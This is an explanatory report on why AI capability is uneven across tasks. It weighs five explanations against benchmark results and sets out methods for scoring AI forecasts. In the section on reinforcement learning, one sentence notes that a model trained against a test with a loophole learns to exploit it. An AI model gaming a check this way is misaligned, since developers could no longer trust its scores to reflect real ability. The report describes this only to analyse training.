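# Which Explanation of Uneven AI Capability Makes the Sharpest Near-Term Predictions

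## Uneven AI capability and five explanations of it

The best AI systems match human experts at some tasks and fail at others that most adults find trivial. Researchers call this pattern jagged capability, or jaggedness. It makes future AI capabilities hard to predict, because a task's difficulty for people and a model's success at similar tasks are both poor guides to whether the model will succeed. Five explanations of the pattern are in circulation, based on how easily people can check the results, how much training material exists, how much of the skill nobody has written down, how long the task takes, and how much effort companies put in.

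Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of it comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models with each other or with groups of people.

### One model, two results

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a good example of uneven capability because its strong and weak results are both recent. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Such problems can take an expert weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

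A month later the same model, Astra, ranked first among 25 on a very different test but scored far below ordinary people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 522 questions about photographs and video clips, which an attentive adult can answer by inference from the scene, without specialist knowledge. Twenty people got 93.1% right, while Astra got 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Elorian, one of the two companies that built the test, gives an example in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). The question shows a long row of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit on the shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Astra and leading models from Google and Anthropic all answered, on each of three attempts, that there was too little space.

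The human score is high partly because of how the questions were selected. Reviewers threw out about 85% of the 3,466 draft questions and kept only those whose answers they agreed on unanimously, and people tend to do well on questions selected this way. This probably does not account for a gap of nearly 40 points. The gap remained when Guo and colleagues ran Astra inside software that let it use tools and work through a question in many steps. It reached 59.3% on a subset of 388 questions.

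Examples of AI failure go out of date fast, so an explanation of uneven capability has to account for limits that shift within months. In April 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, used ARC-AGI-3 as the standard illustration of unevenness. The test is a collection of game-like puzzles without instructions, which untrained people could solve and the leading AI systems could not. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup used by the ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with a second setup, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

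### Where the word comes from

Researchers noticed that AI capability was uneven before they called it "jaggedness". The Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed surprisingly little computation for reasoning and a great deal for perception.

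The term "jagged" came into use for AI capability in 2023 with a field experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, some of whom used OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality, as co-author Ethan Mollick reported in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. On a task that looked comparable but was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The "frontier" is the line between these two kinds of task, and it is jagged because the consultants could not tell from a task's apparent difficulty which side it was on.

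In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe the models themselves. He contrasted them with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, formalizes the idea by modeling "pockets" of competence beside "holes" of high error. Such a system can have excellent average performance and still be hard to use, because its user does not know where the holes are.

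### Measuring unevenness

A mark out of 15 in mathematics and a percentage of puzzles solved do not compare directly, so a measure of unevenness needs a common scale. Morris and colleagues propose to use the variation among people. For each task $i$, take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the average human score $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which expresses how widely people's scores spread around their average:

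$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A value of +1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average, ahead of roughly 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap the values, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the capped values over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}$ is their mean:

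$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

$J$ is zero if the model is better than people by the same amount at every task, or worse by the same amount. The index therefore measures unevenness separately from overall strength. People are also uneven across tasks, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would not count as jagged.

The paper works through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which humans average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, on which humans average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

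| Model | Mathematics contest | Visual puzzles | Mean of the two | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, or +1.99 | 41%, or −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, or +2.29 | 75%, or +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these figures the newer model is both stronger and smoother, but two tasks are too few to establish this, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method. With two tasks the index is half the distance between the two values, so it depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. If both models also scored two standard deviations below the human average on a third test, the index would be about 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model the more jagged one. The results also depend on the human comparison group. The contest average comes from strong students, and a comparison with the general public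 would raise both mathematics values.

Any such index also has the faults of the benchmarks it is built on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists several in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The test questions, or close variants, may have been in the training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems from before its training ended and much worse on later ones. The percentage of correct answers also doesn't show how fragile they are. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that models did much worse on school arithmetic problems when one irrelevant detail was added, such as the remark that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average. High scores also may not carry over to a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None met the institute's standard for an employee,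 including the two that lead its general index of capability.

### The five explanations

All five explanations relate to how a model acquires a skill, which begins with imitation. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this stage with the sliding-tile puzzle in which a player puts the numbers 1 to 15 in order. Bhatia writes out solved games as strings of symbols, the starting board followed by each move, and trains a small model to predict the next symbol. A model that predicts well enough is, in effect, choosing moves. A large language model learns to predict words in the same way, from much of what people have put on the internet. At this stage, it can learn only from what people have recorded.

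The verifiability explanation concerns a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works only where scoring is quick, cheap and reliable. Mathematics answers can be marked right or wrong and code can be run against tests, but nobody has a comparable test for a good philosophy essay. On this account, AI is strong where people can check results easily and weak elsewhere. In The Irish Times, Gans argues that programming has a feedback loop that shows what is working, and he therefore considers coding unrepresentative of what AI does in general.

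Proponents of the data-abundance explanation emphasize the first stage. They argue that a model does well on tasks for which its training data contains many varied examples, and badly on tasks unlike them. Mitchell holds a version of this view; in The Yale Review she describes systems that struggle once a task differs enough from their training data. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as finding that a leading model reads analog clocks correctly only about half the time. Part of the reason may be that the internet's huge number of clock photographs mostly show the hands in a few positions, such as ten past ten.

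The third explanation is tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to do something without being able to put it into words, such as keeping a bicycle upright or sensing that a guest wants to leave. If nobody can state a skill, nobody writes it down, and a model that learns from written material misses it. Unlike a plain shortage of data, this problem would not be solved by collecting more text. In 2014, the economist David Autor made a similar argument about automation in general, which he called "Polanyi's paradox" after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Guo and colleagues come close to the same idea when they define an intuitive inference as one that people can make even when they find the reasons hard to articulate.

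The task-horizon explanation is that models become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argued in 2025 that models which pass difficult exams may still be of limited help in everyday work because they cannot yet carry out long sequences of actions reliably. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Real models sometimes notice and fix their errors, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

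Another explanation is commercial effort, in which companies direct their limited money, staff and computing power at the skills they expect to be profitable, and those skills improve. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, a single-author theoretical paper, gives a mathematical version of this idea in which a lasting concentration of training effort on some abilities guarantees a minimum spread in how much abilities gain. But Shu defines effort as the amount of adjustment inside the model during training, so applying the result to company budgets requires a further assumption. There are hints that different developers produce different profiles. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's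 Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These scores are compatible with different priorities at the two companies, but they don't measure spending.

All five explanations may be partly true. Programming is the most conspicuous success of current AI, but it fits all five, so it is almost useless for choosing between them. A computer can check code, the internet is full of it, programmers have written down much of their craft, many coding jobs break up into short pieces, and companies earn money from the results. The causes also reinforce one another, since a company has good reason to spend money where checking is easy, and that money buys data.

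Looking inside the models has not settled which explanation is right. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the model computes them. The paper trains a network on an artificial task where both are known. The network must predict the next board of records using a sum over the current board together with a hidden state from earlier boards. As it learned to predict, it became better at some sums than others, which explained some but not all of its errors. Some unevenness may therefore come from how skills build on one another inside a network, which is not one of the five explanations.

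Failures are nearly as easy to explain as successes. Astra fails to judge how many more books would fit on the shelf of law journals. The data explanation fits this failure because few photographs come with a note of that number. Explanations based on tacit knowledge and commercial incentives also fit, because people judge the gap without being able to say how, and no company's business depends on judging shelves. Verifiability fits less well because the question has a definite answer, but a proponent can reply that nobody has yet turned such questions into large-scale training. Task horizon fits worst, since Astra fails at a question that takes a person seconds but succeeds at a FrontierMath problem that may take an expert weeks. Even then, a defender can say that length matters only among tasks of the same kind.

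Each explanation, then, can be made to sound right after the event. A person who has to plan needs an explanation that rules out, in advance, results that could turn up within a year or two. Evidence can show which of the five rules out the most results of this kind.

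## How to tell a sharp prediction from a loose one

An explanation that can account for any result after the fact gains no support from accounting for one more. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, illustrated this with the work of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced behavior to feelings of inferiority and with whom Popper had worked for a time. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Adler's theory explains both, because the first man may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behavior that the theory failed to fit, and he came to see this as a weakness, though the theory's admirers considered it a strength.

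### Risk and rescue

Popper contrasted Adler with Einstein, whose theory of gravity implied that light bends as it passes the sun, so stars close to the sun during an eclipse should appear slightly out of place. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for the shift in 1919, and a clear failure to find it would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if someone "unenlightened by the theory in question" would have expected a different result. He added in a footnote that older physics could also produce about half of the shift if light behaved like a stream of projectiles. A forecast that merely said "the stars will shift" would have fit both theories, so a sharp prediction needs a number, in this case the size of the shift.

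A single bad result rarely settles whether a theory is wrong. Karl Popper accepted this, since the measurement may be at fault instead (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory even after it has failed. His example is that astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades after they learned that it could not explain a drift in Mercury's orbit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016).

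Imre Lakatos distinguished a theory's "hard core" of central claims from a "protective belt" of further assumptions. To predict what will appear in the night sky, for example, an astronomer needs the positions and masses of the planets as well as Newton's laws. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change the belt. Lakatos accepted such a change if the amended theory predicted things that neither its earlier version nor its rivals had predicted, and if some of these predictions came true. Newton's theory did well by this standard, since Edmond Halley used it to predict correctly when and where a comet would return. Lakatos thought Marxism did badly, because its followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialized society and explained why it came in Russia only after it had happened.

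Suppose a proponent of the verifiability explanation excuses Astra's mistake about the shelf of law journals by saying that nobody has yet trained models on such questions at scale. This changes the protective belt. The change is fair if the proponent also predicts how far scores will rise, and how soon, once a company does that training, but without that prediction it only protects the explanation.

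### The procedure

Anyone can repeat the following steps with a published claim about what AI will or will not be able to do.

1. Copy the claim word for word, with its date. A paraphrase tends to repair the vagueness of the original.
2. Write down every assumption needed to get from the explanation to the claim, such as "companies will keep spending at the present rate".
3. Give the claim 0, 1 or 2 points on each line of the table below.
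4. Record separately whether the explanation implies the claim or its proponent merely also believes it.
5. Choose a baseline, meaning the simple forecast that the claim has to beat, and write down which result would count as a failure.
6. When the date arrives, resolve the claim by that rule and calculate its score.

The five-point test in step 3 is original to this report. It combines Popper's idea of risk with the details needed to check a claim. No one has validated it as a measuring instrument.

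| The claim gives | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | None, or an open-ended class such as "reasoning" | A recognizable field, such as bookkeeping | A specific task or test that other people can obtain |
| A measure | None ("good at") | A kind of measure without a scoring rule ("accurate") | A score with its conditions, such as which tools the model may use |
| A date or rate | None | A loose period ("within a few years") | A calendar date, or a rate such as doubling every six months |
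| A threshold or probability | None | A rough word ("most", "likely") | A number |
| A risk of being wrong | Nearly everyone already expected the outcome | Informed people disagreed about it | Most informed people, or the baseline, pointed the other way |

Three invented claims about Humanity's Sixth Sense, on which Astra scored 53.6%, show how the points work. "AI will go on struggling with common sense" gets no points. "Some model will score above 53.6% on the test by July 2027" gets 8, with none for risk, because almost everyone would expect an improvement within nine months. "No model will reach 70% on the test without extra tools by July 2027, with probability 0.8" gets 8 for its details and at least 1 for risk. A scorer who remembers how quickly AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in 2026 might give it 2 for risk.

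The second claim's total of 8 is a reason to look at the separate marks as well as the sum, because a forecaster can be precise about something trivial. The mark for risk depends most on judgment, and the best evidence for it is what other people were forecasting at the time. The test measures only how much a claim commits its author to, so a claim with 10 points can be false.

Step 4 is needed because people who hold an explanation also hold many other opinions, and their forecasts may rest on those instead. Suppose an economist who favors the tacit-knowledge explanation forecasts that AI will not replace hospital nurses by 2028. If the forecast rests on licensing law, or on how slowly hospitals buy equipment, its success is not evidence for the tacit-knowledge explanation. One can check this by imagining that the forecast fails and asking whether the explanation would then need to change.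 If the economist could attribute the failure to the law changing faster than expected, the explanation did not imply the forecast. An explanation seldom implies a number on its own, so "implies" here means that the claim follows from the explanation together with the assumptions from step 2.

People who score old forecasts already know how things turned out, which makes a wrong forecast look vaguer or sillier than it was. The best protection is to score each forecast from its wording alone, and to have a second person who hasn't seen the results do the same.

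### Escape clauses

An escape clause is wording that keeps a claim from being proved wrong, whatever happens. Popper called this a soothsayer's trick, because a soothsayer who predicts vaguely enough can hardly fail. The examples below are invented, but they resemble claims made in AI commentary.

- **The class that defines itself.** "AI will master solvable tasks." If a model masters a task, the task was solvable, and if it does not, it wasn't.
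- **The date that never arrives.** "In the coming years, AI will transform accounting." No particular year can prove this wrong.
- **The word redefined after the result.** A proponent says that AI will stay weak at whatever nobody can check, and lists poetry. A model then writes poems that readers prefer to those of published poets, and the proponent says that reader ratings were a kind of check all along.
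- **The elastic standard.** "Models will not really understand contracts." Any success can turn out not to be real understanding.
- **The unstated condition.** "AI will read X-rays as well as radiologists", to which the author later adds "if companies had made a serious effort".
- **The bare possibility.** "AI could replace translators by 2028." The claim is compatible with every translator keeping her job.

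Redefinition is a particular problem in AI because the meanings of its central terms change. Two people can watch the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies as "AGI", artificial general intelligence. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of published forecasts with verdicts, recommends tying predictions to something observable because "AGI" becomes a less useful term over time.

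Forecasters can also explain away a failed prediction that was clearly worded. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts defended failed forecasts by arguing that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists two more defenses in its summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's later book, that the forecast was only off on timing and that the forecaster had bad luck. Some of these excuses are true, since a company may miss a threshold by one point because of a bug. Forecasters can set a margin beforehand to allow for such cases, for example by counting anything within two points of the threshold as unresolved.

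### What vague wording costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean favorable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, retell the story and measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are put into vague categories.

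"The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment" analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, all as numerical percentages. It rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a coarser category and calculated how much the error grew. With only two categories, roughly equivalent to "we believe" and its opposite, the average error rose by 31%. With three, like low, medium and high confidence, it rose by 12%. The seven terms that US intelligence analysts officially use, each tied to a range of percentages, raised it by only 0.7%. The error grew far more for the best forecasters than for the rest, and for the top 2%, using two categories raised the median error by 142%.

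Researchers got these figures by altering numerical forecasts on a computer, not by having volunteers forecast in words. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before each question closed, so the penalty may differ for forecasts a year or two ahead. The small loss from the seven official terms also depends on readers knowing the range each term covers.

Most readers do not interpret phrases like "very likely" as officially defined. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought the analysts meant. The researchers then divided the overlap between each person's range and the official one by the total span the two ranges covered. For example, someone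 who reads "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, shares 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the sentence gave the official range in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped little, because about half of the participants who had one never opened it.

People disagreed more about what probability "unlikely" conveys than about "likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". This matters for skeptical claims about AI, which are usually phrased negatively.

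"Possible" is worse still. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe a synthesis of 20 studies in which some readers took "possible" to mean near 0% and others near 50%. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand the word for anything from 17% to 89%. Petridis and colleagues also gave eleven such words to 19 language models, which put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. A chatbot used to turn old statements into probabilities will therefore probably give higher odds than people would to whatever the author called possible.

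A forecaster who states a number can be checked, but she can still be wrong. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that Tetlock's long study of expert judgment collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that non-experts did worse and simple algorithms did better. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when experts are 90% confident of something, it happens about 70% of the time.

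Vague forecasts can still be scored. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* scores published forecasts that are vague about both the event and its likelihood, using the probability that their wording suggests to a reader. The scorer then has to say whose reading it is. Several readers who do not know the outcome are better than one who does, and wide disagreement among them is a reason to withhold the score.

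### Scoring a forecast after the date has passed

The usual penalty for a probability is the Brier score. Write the forecast as $p$, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. For a forecast of 0.6, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. Answering 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25, so that is a natural baseline to beat. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

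Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says 0.7, her expected penalty is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. If she says 0.9 to sound decisive, it rises to $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. Tetlock described experts who make this second kind of forecast, being 90% sure of things that happen 70% of the time. On those questions, their overconfidence canceled the benefit of their knowledge, since a person who said 50% every time would have scored the same.

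The Brier score of a single forecast is weak evidence of its quality, because a careful forecaster who says 0.7 will be on the wrong side three times in ten. Scores also depend on which questions people choose to answer. Proponents who forecast only near-certainties will score very well, which is one reason the five-point test includes a risk line. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts about 2025 it evaluated overestimated AI, and it warns that people who expect impressive results are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

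A scorer can compare two explanations by dividing the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. If the result had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, it favors the first by 4 to 1. If the probability was 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the result favors neither, even if it is impressive. AI's success at programming fits all five explanations, so it doesn't favor any of them.

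A confident forecast loses more support if it fails than it gains if it succeeds, unless its rival is confident in the opposite direction. Suppose the first explanation gave a result a probability of 0.9 and the rival gave it 0.6. If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio favors the first by only 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't occur, the ratio favors the rival by 4 to 1, because the rival gave that outcome a probability of 0.4 and the first gave it 0.1.

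Ratios from separate results multiply. If a person starts with no preference between two explanations, and one result favors one of them 4 to 1 and another favors the same one 3 to 1, that person should hold odds of 12 to 1. This works only if the results are independent. Two mathematics tests that the same model took in the same week are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The calculation also needs probabilities that each side wrote down beforehand, because people asked afterwards tend to remember giving the result a higher probability than they did.

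Some forecasts are single numbers, such as a score on a test, without a probability attached. For these the useful figure is skill, which compares the forecast's error with that of the baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Suppose the best model scores 40% on a test today, a forecaster predicts 75% for a year from now, and the result is 70%. Her forecast is off by 5 points. A baseline of no change gives 40%, which is off by 30 points, so her skill is $1 - 5/30$, or 0.83. But if the best score also rose by 25 points over the past year, a baseline that continues the trend gives 65%. That is off by 5 points too, so her skill against that baseline is 0.

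The choice of baseline can therefore greatly affect a forecaster's reputation, and the scorer has to make it before the result is in. For a task that AI already does to some extent, the fair baseline is usually a continued trend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) is mostly critical of extrapolation but concedes that it is often the more reliable method for such tasks. For a task that AI cannot do at all, there is no trend to continue. He warns that a straight line drawn through scores near zero could put success decades or centuries away, and that benchmark scores do not rise in straight lines. The simplest baseline is then no change, but it is weak over more than a year or so, because beating it shows only that the forecaster expected progress.

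### Whether an explanation has to forecast anything

Many people who explain uneven capability would say they are trying to understand why something strange happens, which does not require predicting when it will happen next. Geologists understand earthquakes well but cannot predict their dates. Popper partly agreed. He did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even myths had helped people understand nature.

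Geology, however, does rule out some outcomes. It predicts that most large earthquakes will strike along the edges of tectonic plates, and a century of great earthquakes far from any edge would refute it. An explanation of uneven capability can also make a refutable prediction without specifying what companies will do next year. For example, it could predict that if somebody builds a reliable automatic check for a task, scores will rise by a stated amount within a stated time. This prediction gets full marks for its date because it gives a rate that starts when the condition is met. An experimenter could also test it by building the check.

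People also use explanations to plan, whether or not their authors intended it. Erdil's example is a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne on which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do only what a programmer can spell out in rules for every contingency, so computers would do best where people could specify a problem and measure success. This was a sensible account of software at the time, but deep learning then produced systems that write essays and answer questions without anyone having written the rules. Erdil adds that clear measures of success still matter because they make it easier to train a model by reinforcement learning. The old conclusion therefore partly holds, but for a different reason, and a scorer should not credit the new explanation with forecasts based on the old one.

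Erdil argues that trends only help forecast tasks AI can already do a little. For other tasks, he says, a forecaster has to reason from causes, such as how much training data a task offers and how hard it is to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Those two causes are close to the data-abundance and verifiability explanations. If he is right, explanations are the only way to forecast the tasks people most want to know about, and refusing to forecast with them gives up their main practical use. But his evidence is mostly a list of failed extrapolations, which does not show that reasoning from causes would have done better, and Frey and Osborne were themselves reasoning from a cause.

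An explanation can therefore score low on the five-point test and still be true. Tacit knowledge might be the reason AI fails at some kinds of work even if nobody who says so has ever named a task and a date. But a hospital deciding whom to train for 2028 can't yet use a low-scoring explanation to tell which jobs to protect.

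## What the verifiability explanation predicts

Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1 model, published a version of the verifiability explanation in July 2025. Andrej Karpathy, who had used the phrase "jagged intelligence" the year before, published another in November. Both base their arguments on how reinforcement learning works.

### From a check to a skill

Suppose a company wants a model to write programs that sort lists of names. Its engineers write tests that run each program on a few lists and compare the output with the right order. The model writes a hundred programs, and the tests give each one a reward of 1 or 0. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, training then adjusts the model for each attempt by an amount proportional to

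$$r - b$$

where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $b$ is the average reward of recent attempts. An attempt that beats the average becomes more likely, and one that falls below it becomes less likely.

If every attempt earns the same reward, $r - b$ is always zero and the model learns nothing. So an easy check doesn't help with a task the model always fails. If one attempt in a million would succeed and the company can run 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that all of them will fail. Wei says in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitating people's solutions is useful for lifting the pass rate above zero, after which a model does better by learning from its own attempts. Even under the verifiability explanation, then, training needs some recorded human work to get started.

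Once some attempts succeed, how much the model can practice depends on how quickly each attempt can be checked. A two-second test running on a thousand computers at once returns 43.2 million results a day, while a study of whether a diet improves health takes several years to return one.

The check also has to be right. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict, at random, on a fraction $e$ of attempts. A method that really succeeds with probability $p$ then passes the check with probability

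$$e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

If a check gives the wrong result at random with probability $e$, the measured difference between a good method and a bad one shrinks by the factor $1 - 2e$, and the number of attempts needed to tell them apart grows by roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$. Training needs about 1.6 times as many attempts when the check is wrong 10% of the time, and about six times as many at 30%. At 50%, the check gives no information. More practice can make up for random mistakes, but not for consistent ones. If a test has a loophole, a model trained against it learns to exploit the loophole, and gets better at exploiting it with further attempts.

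### Verifier's law

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* begins with the difference in effort between doing a task and checking it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

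He then states his "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability into five properties, which the table below applies to four tasks. The marks for the hexagon problem are Wei's own, and the rest are based on his definitions.

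| Property | Fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest larger one | A photo question with an answer key | A computer-checkable proof of an open conjecture | A new diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
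| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the conjecture is stated correctly | No |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked from worse to better | Yes | Only by averaging over many questions | No | Partly |

The hexagon problem comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Wei points out that AlphaEvolve needs to do well on only one problem. Ordinary training succeeds if the model can handle problems it has not seen, but someone who wants the smallest hexagon does not care whether the system can do anything else.

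A check can therefore help both while a company trains a model and while someone uses it on a new problem. Yegon Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* treats training and use as searches that use a verifier, and notes that they can overlap. A model may train on programming problems with complete tests and later have to infer the tests for a new problem from written instructions, which makes the later check weaker. Anyone who scores a claim about "verifiable" tasks needs to know which check the claim concerns.

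Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he notes, benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes very few hard-to-verify tasks, and we can learn little from it about whether AI did worse on them. An older post on Wei's site also contains a counterexample, where he wrote that language models became good at summarization and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests for those skills.

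In the post, Wei also says he believes that AI will solve "any solvable problem that fits those five properties" and will do so "in the next few years". If "a few" means three to five, the deadline falls between July 2028 and July 2030.

### Karpathy's three conditions

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, compares AI with the arrival of ordinary computers. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps in advance, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, the best predictor is whether a system can practice the task. He says practice requires a task to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the beginning; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt.

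These conditions overlap with Wei's properties but are looser, since Karpathy does not require that everyone agree on what a good solution is. One of his examples of a verifiable goal is the time people spend watching videos, which a company can measure precisely even if nobody agrees that more of it is good.

Karpathy expects AI to progress rapidly in mathematics, code and "anything that looks like puzzles with correct answers", possibly beyond the best experts. He expects it to lag in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. He allows for exceptions, because a model may pick up an unverifiable skill by imitation or by generalizing from other skills, which he describes as "fingers crossed".

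These lists are more useful than a general statement about verifiability, but they conflict on some tasks. Humanity's Sixth Sense, on which people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, consists of puzzles with correct answers, so by the first list AI should be racing ahead on it. But the puzzles require common-sense inferences about real scenes, so by the second list AI should be lagging. Karpathy's essay gives no rule for deciding which list applies. People would naturally choose the one that fits the result, which is the second for Astra's score and would be the first if a model reached 93% in 2028.

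### What the wording lets through

Wei's phrase "possible to solve" makes his law hard to test on unsolved problems. An AI proof of an open conjecture would count in the law's favor, but a failure to find one might only mean that the conjecture is false or has no proof of manageable length. A scorer can avoid this problem by counting only tasks that people already do. Twenty people have shown that Humanity's Sixth Sense is possible, and its answer key makes it easy to check, so if Wei's law holds, some model should match them within a few years. Astra's score in 2026 doesn't yet count against the law, but the same score in 2030 would.

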